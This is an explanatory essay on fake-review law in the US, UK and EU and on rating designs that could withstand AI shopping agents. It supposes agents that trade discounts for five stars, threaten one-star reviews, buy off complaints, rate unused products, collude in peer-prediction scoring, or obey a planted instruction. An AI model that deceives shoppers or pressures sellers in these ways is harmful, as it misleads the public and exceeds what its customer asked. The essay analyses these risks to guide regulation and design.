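A review is fake under the rule if it misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A star rating without words counts as a review. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff explain that the ban covers false accounts of experiences but not insincere opinions. A reviewer who finds a kettle ugly can therefore call it beautiful, but a review that says the kettle is watertight is fake if it leaked when the reviewer used it.

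A "business" is anyone who sells products or services, including companies that sell AI services. Ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they write in reviews, or for taking money to post five stars. Websites that only host other people's reviews aren't liable for fakes either, and the rule doesn't require them to check for fakes.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, a figure the FTC still quoted in April 2026. A court can impose it only if the business knew that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule banned it, or if the circumstances made this plain. That requirement comes from the FTC Act, the agency's main statute, and applies in addition to the knowledge requirements in the table.

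If a seller gains $10 from a bought review, a fine of $53,088 would make the purchase unprofitable even if the chance of paying it were only one in 5,300. But courts can set lower penalties, and shoppers can't sue under the rule. *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026) notes that class actions in Florida, California and Illinois have used state laws against some of the same behaviour.

### Who answers for what an agent does

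American law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, lets two programs form a binding contract even if no person has seen its terms. So if a shop's agent promises a discount, the law treats that as the shop's promise.

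Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. California now bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A shop that hires another company to run its agent is also unlikely to escape responsibility. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* predicts that the FTC will hold companies liable for what third parties do on their behalf, whatever their contracts say.

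It is harder to establish what a shop knew about its agent's conduct. Suppose a shop tells its agent to raise its rating to 4.8 stars, and the agent starts offering discounts for praise. The shop has broken the rule, so the FTC can seek an order to stop it, but whether the FTC can also get a fine depends on what the shop knew. The shop will find it hard to plead ignorance if its message records contain 500 such offers, but it has a better excuse if its agent made one odd offer.

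When a human agent breaks the law for a client, the victim can often sue both the agent and the client. Software cannot be sued, but the company that supplies it could be a defendant in the human agent's place. Courts have not settled how far they will allow such suits.

### A seller's agent offers a discount for five stars

Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer's agent that the customer will get $5 off her next order if she leaves a five-star review. The shop breaks the rule if it gives her the discount, even if she loves the product and mentions the discount in her review. She doesn't break the rule by accepting it.

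It is less clear whether the rule covers an offer that she turns down, because the rule bans "providing" a reward. The FTC could still challenge the offer under the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general.

Hinting at such a condition counts as well. FTC staff give the example of a steakhouse that offers customers a coupon to "tell us how much you loved your visit". An AI agent could set a condition without hinting at it. For example, it could offer a reward for any honest review, but learn to give bigger discounts next time to customers who left five stars. No message would mention praise, so an investigator would have to compare discounts across many customers to find the condition.

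The agent could also offer the reward only to customers it predicts will be happy. FTC staff say the rule allows a business to reward a review that it expects, but doesn't require, to be positive, though this may still violate the FTC Act. Better predictions would make it easier to inflate ratings this way without requiring praise in return for the reward.

### A buyer's agent offers to sell praise

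The customer's agent could also make the offer, proposing a five-star review for $10 off. If the shop agrees, it is just as liable as if it had made the offer itself, because it has given a reward in exchange for praise. The customer is again not liable. A shop whose own agent accepts such offers automatically could break the rule many times a day without anyone there noticing.

The company behind the customer's agent is probably safe if it only passes on the offer, since it pays no reward. It would be at more risk if its agents regularly sold false accounts of products. FTC staff say brokers of fake reviews are liable for selling them, and a company that took a cut of each deal would look rather like a broker.

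Neither side can rely much on contract law, because courts generally refuse to enforce a bargain that requires someone to break the law. A shop that pays for five stars and gets three probably can't recover its $10. This makes the deals riskier, although an agent could reduce the risk by posting the review the moment the discount arrives.

### A buyer's agent threatens one star

The FTC's ban on threats applies to customers too, but it covers only threats meant to prevent or remove a review. It doesn't cover an agent that writes "refund her or I'll post one star," because that is a threat to publish a review. If the shop pays and the agent posts no review, the ban on buying positive reviews doesn't apply either.

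Extortion law might fill this gap, but it varies from state to state. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person commits theft if they obtain money by threatening to expose a secret that would harm someone's business reputation. The Code gives a defence to people who honestly claim the money as compensation for harm done. A customer who got a refund for a kettle this way could use that defence only if the kettle was broken.

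Courts can also be reluctant to treat pressure over reviews as extortion. In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), business owners accused Yelp of manipulating their reviews to make them buy advertising. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim, reasoning that a threat of economic harm is extortion only if the victim had a right to be free of that harm, and the owners had no right to have Yelp show good reviews. A shop does have a right not to be defamed, so it would have a stronger case against someone who threatened to invent a fault.

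Extortion also requires intent. A customer who tells her agent to threaten the shop has that intent, but one who only typed "get my money back" may not. If the agent came up with the threat itself, there may be nobody to prosecute, unless its maker knew that its agents did this regularly and let them continue. The shop could try to reclaim the money by arguing that it paid under duress, though few shops would go to court over a $25 kettle.

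### A refund in return for deleting a review

The rule bans rewards for "the writing or creation" of reviews, and FTC staff confirm that it doesn't prohibit paying customers to remove or change them. But staff warn that paying customers to take down truthful complaints may violate the FTC Act, because it can distort what other shoppers learn about the business.

This greatly affects the seller's risk. The FTC can't normally fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its usual way of recovering money for consumers in such cases. It can still order the company to stop, and then fine it for disobeying. A seller therefore has a legal reason to prefer buying off complaints to buying five-star reviews. Buying off complaints is also much harder for platforms to detect.

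An agent might instead raise its customer's rating from one star to five. According to the staff's answer, the rule covers neither changed nor deleted reviews. A court might disagree, since a rewritten review is arguably a new one. The staff describe their guidance as neither definitive nor comprehensive.

A shop that hosts its own reviews may also break the ban on hiding negative reviews if it claims to show every review while paying customers to delete the bad ones. Its defence would be that the customers withdrew the reviews.

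The staff say the rule lets a shop contact unhappy customers to fix their problems and ask satisfied ones to update their reviews. The same $25 refund can therefore be good service or a possible violation, depending on whether the shop made it conditional.

### When two agents write the contract

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 could make some deals for silence unlawful. Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews* explains that the Act voids terms in form contracts that restrict customers from posting honest reviews or penalise them for it. The FTC has used the Act against sellers of business opportunities whose contracts forbade customers to criticise them. Companies that put such terms in form contracts can face the same fines as companies that break an FTC rule.

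The Act defines a form contract as one with standardised terms that a seller uses when selling and imposes on an individual without a meaningful opportunity to negotiate them. A shop's checkout terms still fit this definition if an agent clicks "accept", because neither the agent nor its customer can change them. A clause banning bad reviews would therefore still be void.

A settlement between two agents is harder to classify. Suppose the shop's agent offers a customer a $15 refund if she promises never to review the kettle, and her agent negotiates the refund up to $20. She had a chance to negotiate the refund, but the test under the Act is whether she could negotiate the standardised terms. If the shop's agent puts the same promise in every settlement and never removes it, a court could well decide that the promise is still a standard term the shop imposed on her.

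If the shop's agent would have dropped the promise in return for a smaller refund, she had a meaningful opportunity to negotiate. A customer whose shopping agent bargains well could therefore lose the Act's protection. The shop could also argue that its agent wrote new terms for her, or that settling a complaint isn't part of selling a kettle. These questions appear to be untested.

Records of negotiations could help to show whether customers had a meaningful opportunity to negotiate. If 10,000 customers' agents objected to the promise and the shop's agent never removed it, the customers had no such opportunity. Even then, the Act would only protect customers who want to speak. It wouldn't stop a customer from taking $20 and deleting her review without promising anything.

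### An agent reviews a product nobody has used

Suppose a customer's agent gives a kettle four stars before she has opened the box. Readers will assume she has used it, so the review seems to meet the rule's definition of a fake. She isn't liable, because she is an ordinary consumer, and the seller isn't liable if it didn't buy the review.

The ban on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of a business's own products, but the ban on writing or creating them has no such limit. On a literal reading, the company that runs the agent could break the second ban by producing a false review of another business's product. The company would probably argue that the customer is the author and its software only helped her write. This is convincing if she read and approved the review, but much less so if she never saw it.

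An agent can avoid the problem by reporting only what it knows. For example, "Arrived two days early, at the price shown" truthfully describes the purchase without suggesting that anyone has used the product.

Sellers who reward customers for reviews can also become liable. FTC staff list warning signs that bought reviews may be fake, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, or an unusually large number of reviews in a short time. If a seller offers $1 for any honest review and 50 arrive within an hour of delivery, it should suspect that agents wrote them. If it ignores the signs, it may have bought reviews it should have known were fake.

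The FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible, then changed its mind. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews included specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, much as a chatbot might turn "kettle fine, bit loud" into praise for the handle. The final order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates consumer reviews, according to LexBlog.

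In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order on its own initiative, which DLA Piper (2025) called "an exceptionally rare move". The agency had reviewed the case in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan and concluded that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC by then, had opposed the case as a commissioner in 2024.

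The reversal makes a similar case against a toolmaker unlikely for now. It doesn't settle how the rule applies to shopping agents, because the FTC brought the Rytr case under the FTC Act before the rule took effect. A company whose agent chooses the star rating and posts the review also does considerably more than Rytr, which only supplied text that its users could check, correct or throw away.

### What the FTC has enforced

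The FTC's first public action under the rule was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies on December 22, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The template letter gave each company five business days to describe how it would comply. Its example of misconduct was a business that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from their friends and families.

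Two cases from spring 2026 clearly rely on the rule. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. TruHeight had also offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, a trade that a seller's agent might also propose. The FTC later finalised a $4 million judgment, but required TruHeight and its two owners to pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. The case also involved false health claims, so the payment doesn't measure the penalty for fake reviews alone.

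In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service at the FTC's request. According to the FTC, the company created thousands of listings for nonexistent repair firms and posted five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) cites the rule.

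Three cases from autumn 2026 also involve reviews, but their connection to the rule is less clear. The first concerns Digital Forensics, an Ohio company that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's sexual images. *Young Men Were Sextorted* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that a court temporarily barred the company from operating and that the FTC's complaint became public on October 13. The FTC alleges that the company paid Uber drivers to post made-up testimonials and refused partial refunds to customers unless they removed negative reviews, according to Smalley's *FTC* (2026). Smalley does not identify the laws behind these allegations.

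The refund condition resembles the deletion deals that agents could make. Before the rule existed, the FTC had already accused the business-coaching company DK Automation of giving refunds on condition that customers removed their complaints. The FTC also accused both companies of much larger deceptions, so neither case suggests that it would sue an otherwise honest shop over a $20 refund.

On October 22 the FTC (2026) announced a lawsuit accusing GovAssist, Entry LLC and Scott Zuckerman of posing as the federal government to travellers who needed passport services. The announcement's title mentions fake reviews, but that doesn't show that the case relies on the FTC's rule on fake reviews, because the FTC can also challenge them under the FTC Act.

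The fast-fashion retailer Shein agreed in November to pay the largest sum, $100 million. The FTC alleges that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned items. If agents make returns easier, a filter like that would hide reviews from even more dissatisfied customers.

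These allegations closely match the rule's ban on hiding negative reviews. But *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) mentions only a separate rule on late shipping. The $100 million also covers allegations about shipping, customer service and the origin of Shein's cotton, so it would be wrong to call it a fine for suppressing reviews. A court still has to approve the settlement, and Shein told D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, that it was not admitting liability.

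None of these cases concerned a shopping agent. Most involved companies that faked or hid reviews in bulk and left records that investigators could find. A customer's agent that quietly drops one complaint leaves much less evidence, and investigators have far less reason to pursue it.

### Platforms' duties in Britain and the European Union

Unlike the American rule, British law requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. This duty comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025. The Act also bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, or reviews that hide that someone rewarded the writer.

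The Act defines a fake review as one that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. An agent's four-star rating of an unopened kettle fits that definition very well. The customer is no more liable than she would be in the United States, but the platform must take reasonable steps against the review, whoever wrote it.

The duty may even apply to traded ratings, because it covers misleading information derived from reviews, such as an average score, as well as the reviews themselves. If many sellers on a site were buying off complaints, the scores would mislead shoppers, and the regulator could ask what the site had done about it. The site could reasonably answer that it had no way to detect a single private deal.

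That regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Google promised the authority in January 2025 that it would do more to detect fake reviews and punish those responsible, and Amazon did the same in June 2025. Both promises resulted from investigations under older law, which did not allow such fines. The authority opened its first investigations under the new Act in November 2025, into pricing and sales tactics.

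EU law relies more on disclosure. Since May 2022, a business that shows consumer reviews has had to tell shoppers whether and how it ensures that the reviews come from people who bought or used the product. If it claims that they do, it must take reasonable steps to check. The words "bought or used" leave a gap for agents, because a site can confirm that a customer's account bought a kettle even if nobody has used it.

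The EU also bans businesses from submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote products. For serious cross-border violations, member states must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries affected.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to deal with illegal content when someone reports it, but bars governments from making them monitor everything users post. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Amazon's store, must also assess and reduce serious risks from manipulation of their services, including automated manipulation. If shopping agents began trading or producing ratings on a large scale, Amazon would probably have to treat this as one of those risks.

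## Which rating rules would withstand shopping agents?

A rating rule can withstand shopping agents only if it still works when haggling, writing a convincing review and opening a new account take almost no effort or money.

### Hiding ratings until both sides have rated

Until 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as the guest or host submitted it, so whoever wrote second could reward praise or retaliate against criticism. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an experiment in which Airbnb hid some users' reviews until both sides had submitted theirs. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Airbnb also revealed reviews two weeks after checkout, so neither side could keep a complaint hidden by not submitting a review.

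Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests wrote negative comments 12% more often under the new rule, and hosts 17% more often. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer read a host's criticism and retaliate. Both sides wrote more reviews, partly out of curiosity about what the other had written.

Fradkin's *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* found no effect on market outcomes, even in large samples. Guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, about a hundredth of a star, which may have been too little to change where later guests stayed.

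Hidden ratings would stop an agent from retaliating against a review it has read, but two agents could still agree by message to give each other five stars. Hiding ratings also does nothing on a site like Amazon, where sellers don't rate customers and instead pay them to keep quiet.

### Making ratings final

If customers could never delete or change a rating, a seller would have no reason to pay for a deletion, but the bargaining would probably happen earlier. An agent can make its offer before posting a rating, and a seller who knows that a one-star rating is permanent will pay more to prevent it.

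The worst withdrawal rule let two traders agree to erase each other's complaints. *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2018) used a model to show that purely self-interested traders would never cooperate under this rule, because a cheat could always post a complaint of his own and withdraw it in exchange for the removal of the complaint against him. Human traders were too honest or too angry to behave quite like that, but agents might come closer. When Bolton and colleagues later checked the sites that had used the rule, all of them had dropped it. eBay, Etsy and Discogs no longer let sellers rate buyers the way buyers rate sellers, and often allowed no withdrawals at all, while Uber let each user revise a rating alone.

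Banning all corrections to ratings has drawbacks. In Bolton and colleagues' laboratory market, sellers earned an average of 140 units per round when traders could revise their own ratings, compared with 131 when ratings were final. Sellers' earnings also varied less when revisions were allowed. Outside the laboratory, a customer may need to correct a rating because she rated the wrong kettle, or because she later found that hers leaked only because she had fitted the lid badly.

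As a compromise, the site could let her add a dated note while keeping the original rating visible. Suppose a one-star review costs the seller $20 in later profit, and a note saying that the seller sent a working replacement halves that loss. The seller would then pay at most $10 for a note, compared with $20 for a deletion, and later shoppers would still learn that the first kettle leaked. The site would need a separate way to remove plain mistakes, and agents would flood it with requests if asking were free.

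### Settling refunds before ratings open

A site could also let the customer post a rating only after it has settled any refund. The seller would then have to pay before the customer could post. A customer who promised to stay silent for $20 could take the money and post one star anyway, so the seller would have little reason to trust her promise.

Agents could undo this protection. A seller deals with most customers only once, but it might deal with one company's agent thousands of times. If that agent always kept its promises, sellers would learn to pay it in advance.

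Delaying a review during a dispute also hurts other shoppers, since a seller could prolong the dispute while continuing to sell a faulty product. A fixed deadline would limit this. An exception for dangerous products also seems sensible, though an agent might describe every fault as dangerous if that got the review posted sooner.

### Counting the customers who say nothing

Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its orders instead of by all its ratings. A customer who leaves no rating then lowers the score as much as one who complains. The table shows both scores for the earlier example, in which a seller with 1,000 orders gets careless and its dissatisfied customers double from 100 to 200.

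| Situation | Good reports | Bad reports | Usual score | Share of orders with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful seller | 90 | 2 | 98% | 9.0% |
| Careless seller | 80 | 4 | 95% | 8.0% |
| Careless seller who buys silence from all four complainers | 80 | 0 | 100% | 8.0% |
| Careless seller who buys praise from all four | 84 | 0 | 100% | 8.4% |
| Careless seller who adds ten fake orders with praise | 90 | 4 | 96% | 8.9% |

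If the careless seller pays unhappy customers not to leave ratings, it gets a perfect score under the usual method but no benefit under the new one. Paying for positive ratings still helps under the new method, and fake orders help most. Because so few customers leave ratings, ten fake ratings nearly hide 100 extra disappointed buyers.

The new score is also unreliable because ratings are scarce. With 1,000 orders, chance alone typically moves a 9% share up or down by almost one percentage point, about as much as the careless seller lost.

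Agents create a further problem because customers may be silent for reasons unrelated to the seller. If half of the careful seller's customers switched to agents that never post, the share would fall to 4.5% with no change in service. If the agents posted five stars by default, the share would rise sharply. The site would have to compare sellers using only customers who shop in the same way, so it would need to know which orders came from agents.

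### Asking customers privately

A seller who buys a rating wants to check that the customer delivered it. If the site asks customers privately whether they would buy from the seller again, and shows the seller only the average of 50 answers, the seller can't tell whether a particular customer kept her side of the deal. Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes for the same reason.

Raters' kindness also inflates private answers less than public ones. This was true on Upwork, the labour market for freelancers, until the site began to publish the private answers. Holtz and Fradkin report that by 2014, more than 80% of Upwork's public ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars.

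An agent could break the secrecy by sending the seller a log of the answer it gave. The site can make such logs nearly useless by letting customers change their private answers until a deadline, since the logged answer might not be the final one. Private answers are better suited to ranking sellers than to replacing reviews, because other shoppers can't read them to find out, for example, that a bottle's lid leaks.

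### Using the site's own records

A marketplace can count returns, refunds and late deliveries without relying on anyone's opinion. If refunds lower a seller's score, a seller who refunds a buyer through the site to prevent a bad review still lowers its own score.

Sellers would look for ways round this, such as paying customers outside the site, making returns awkward, or promising delivery in ten days for parcels that take three. A competitor could also order 50 kettles and send them all back. Its agent could do the paperwork for almost nothing, but the competitor would still tie up its money and might have to pay postage.

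Returns will also be a weaker sign of poor quality if agents make them effortless. A customer might order shoes in three sizes and keep one pair, so shoes with a two-thirds return rate could be good. The site would have to compare each shoe's return rate with those of similar shoes, and give less weight to returns from customers who send back most of what they buy. Its return records would still miss defects that appear after the return period ends, such as a handle that breaks.

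### Paying reviewers to tell the truth

A site could pay reviewers for honesty if it could recognise honest reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, which scores each review using only another reviewer's report.

In their example, half of all kettles are good and half are bad. Good ones please 85% of buyers, and bad ones please 45%. A buyer whose kettle disappoints her should lower her opinion of the model, but she should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the site simply paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, she would do better to lie and call the kettle good.

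Peer prediction uses her report to forecast what another reviewer will say. If she reports a bad kettle, the site forecasts a 54% chance that the other reviewer is pleased. If she reports a good one, it forecasts 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other reviewer's actual report. Since she really believes the chance is 54%, she expects to score

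- 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69 if she tells the truth
- 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75 if she lies.

The site can add a constant to make the payments positive. A reviewer then earns more by telling the truth, as long as she expects the other reviewer to do the same.

The advantage is small, and a $20 bribe could easily outweigh it. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the payments until honesty is worth more than the bribe. In this example, the site would have to pay about $300 per point. If it also guaranteed that no reviewer could lose money, an average review would cost it more than $150, which is far too much for a review of a kettle.

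Reviewers can also beat the system by all giving the same answer. If everyone reports that the kettle is good, regardless of their experience, each scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might collude, and suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in. That could stop two friends from gaming the scores, but not a million copies of a model that all give the same answer.

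In a 2014 experiment by Gao and others, online workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed wage were more truthful, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the workers about the honest strategy, so a real site might do better.

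Agents could coordinate their ratings without communicating. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that reviewers can earn more by all reporting something easy to observe than by examining the product. Shopping agents could easily do this by repeating the star rating already on the page.

Agents that run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, while peer prediction assumes that reviewers agree only because they used the same product. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. With N agents and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information is

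N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies to hardly more. Mixing two models raised the figure for ten agents to only about 2.2.

The questions in that study were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors unusually similar. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using agents from several companies may not provide much independence either.

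*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) has a more hopeful result. It proves that honesty is close to the best strategy in a large enough pool of agents with varied and representative beliefs. A market where most people use one of three models may not have such a pool. This problem largely disappears if agents only pass on what their customers tell them, because each customer has used their own purchase and formed their own opinion.

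### Allowing one account per person

Sybil identities would be far less useful if each person could have only one account. A site could require proof of personhood, evidence that a distinct human is behind each account. For example, an outside organisation could check a passport or scan an iris, then issue a digital token that opens one account on each site. Cryptography can let the site confirm that the token belongs to a unique person without learning who that person is.

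This would make bulk fraud much harder. The operator who used 80 wallets to praise ten agents on the Base blockchain would have needed 80 people. A banned seller would also find it harder to return under a new name, though he could ask a relative to open the account.

The privacy risk depends on who checks reviewers' identities. That organisation may hold passport details or iris scans, and customers can't change their irises after a data breach. Someone reviewing a fertility clinic or a landlord may not trust the cryptography meant to protect their identity enough to write honestly. People without the right documents may not be able to review anything.

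Proof of personhood also can't stop a real person from selling a rating. The Facebook groups that recruited reviewers for Amazon sellers averaged 16,000 members, and many members were presumably real people with their own accounts. People could also rent out their tokens. The price of a false rating would rise from a fraction of a cent to whatever a person charges, which would protect cheap services much better than it would protect a seller with $200 at stake. If an agent uses its customer's token, the token proves that the agent has a human customer, but not that the customer has opened the box.

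### Buying facts about products

Shoppers could depend less on ratings if their agents bought better evidence. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent looking for a used car for under £9,000. It pays the seller 25p for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for a fuller set of records. It also pays other firms to check for unpaid loans and past write-offs, and spends about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks promising. For a £15 engine belt, it would spend only a few pence to confirm that the part fits and check how often customers return the supplier's parts.

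Nobody has tested this market. Ventirozos and Shardlow list collusion, Sybil identities and sellers who withhold bad news among the dangers. An agent can partly deal with withholding by assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. If most kettle sellers offer their return rates and one refuses, that seller's rate is probably high. Under the scheme, paid reviewers would also stake their standing on what they say, much as sellers stake money on a warrant.

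Independent tests are harder for a seller to corrupt, because testers can buy products anonymously and have a reputation to protect. Consumer Reports has built a second prototype, also closed to the public, in which another company's kitchen-shopping agent pays a small fee to use Consumer Reports' blender ratings. Such fees would help with the old problem that reviewers get nothing for helping strangers.

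Agents' payments would not cover every test, however. If testing a kettle costs $500 and each agent pays ten cents for the result, 5,000 agents have to buy it. A popular kettle might attract that many, but one that sells 30 a year will not. Laboratory tests also can't predict whether a novel will move a reader. Ratings from other customers would remain most important for unusual products, small sellers and matters of taste, where there are often few reviews already.

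### Limits that developers could build in

Developers could prevent many traded ratings by splitting an agent into two programs to keep the refund and the review separate. One would negotiate with the seller but be unable to post, change or delete a review. The other would ask the customer what she thought of the kettle and post her answer, without seeing the negotiation. The first program might still promise that no review would be posted, perhaps after reading a planted instruction, but a seller who knew how the agent worked would have no reason to believe it.

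Developers could add a few simpler rules. The agent would leave no rating if the customer didn't answer, ask her before changing a review, and label its reviews so that sites could judge them by suitable standards. Consumer Reports says that its buying agent would need new guardrails and ways to get customers' consent before a public release.

Customers would probably lose little under these limits, if Liu's simple program is a guide. It secured most of the available gain by sending receipts and asking for supervisors. But a developer may fear losing customers to a rival whose agent gets an extra $10 by threatening a bad review. Marketplaces could remove that advantage by admitting only agents that follow common rules, which would also give developers a reason to identify their agents instead of disguising them.

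Outsiders could check compliance by setting up test shops that offer agents $20 to delete a true complaint, then counting how many accept. They couldn't check every agent this way, since anyone can run an open-weight model with the restrictions removed. A customer can also delete the complaint herself without her agent's help, but she would then have to do her own haggling, and that inconvenience protects many ratings now.
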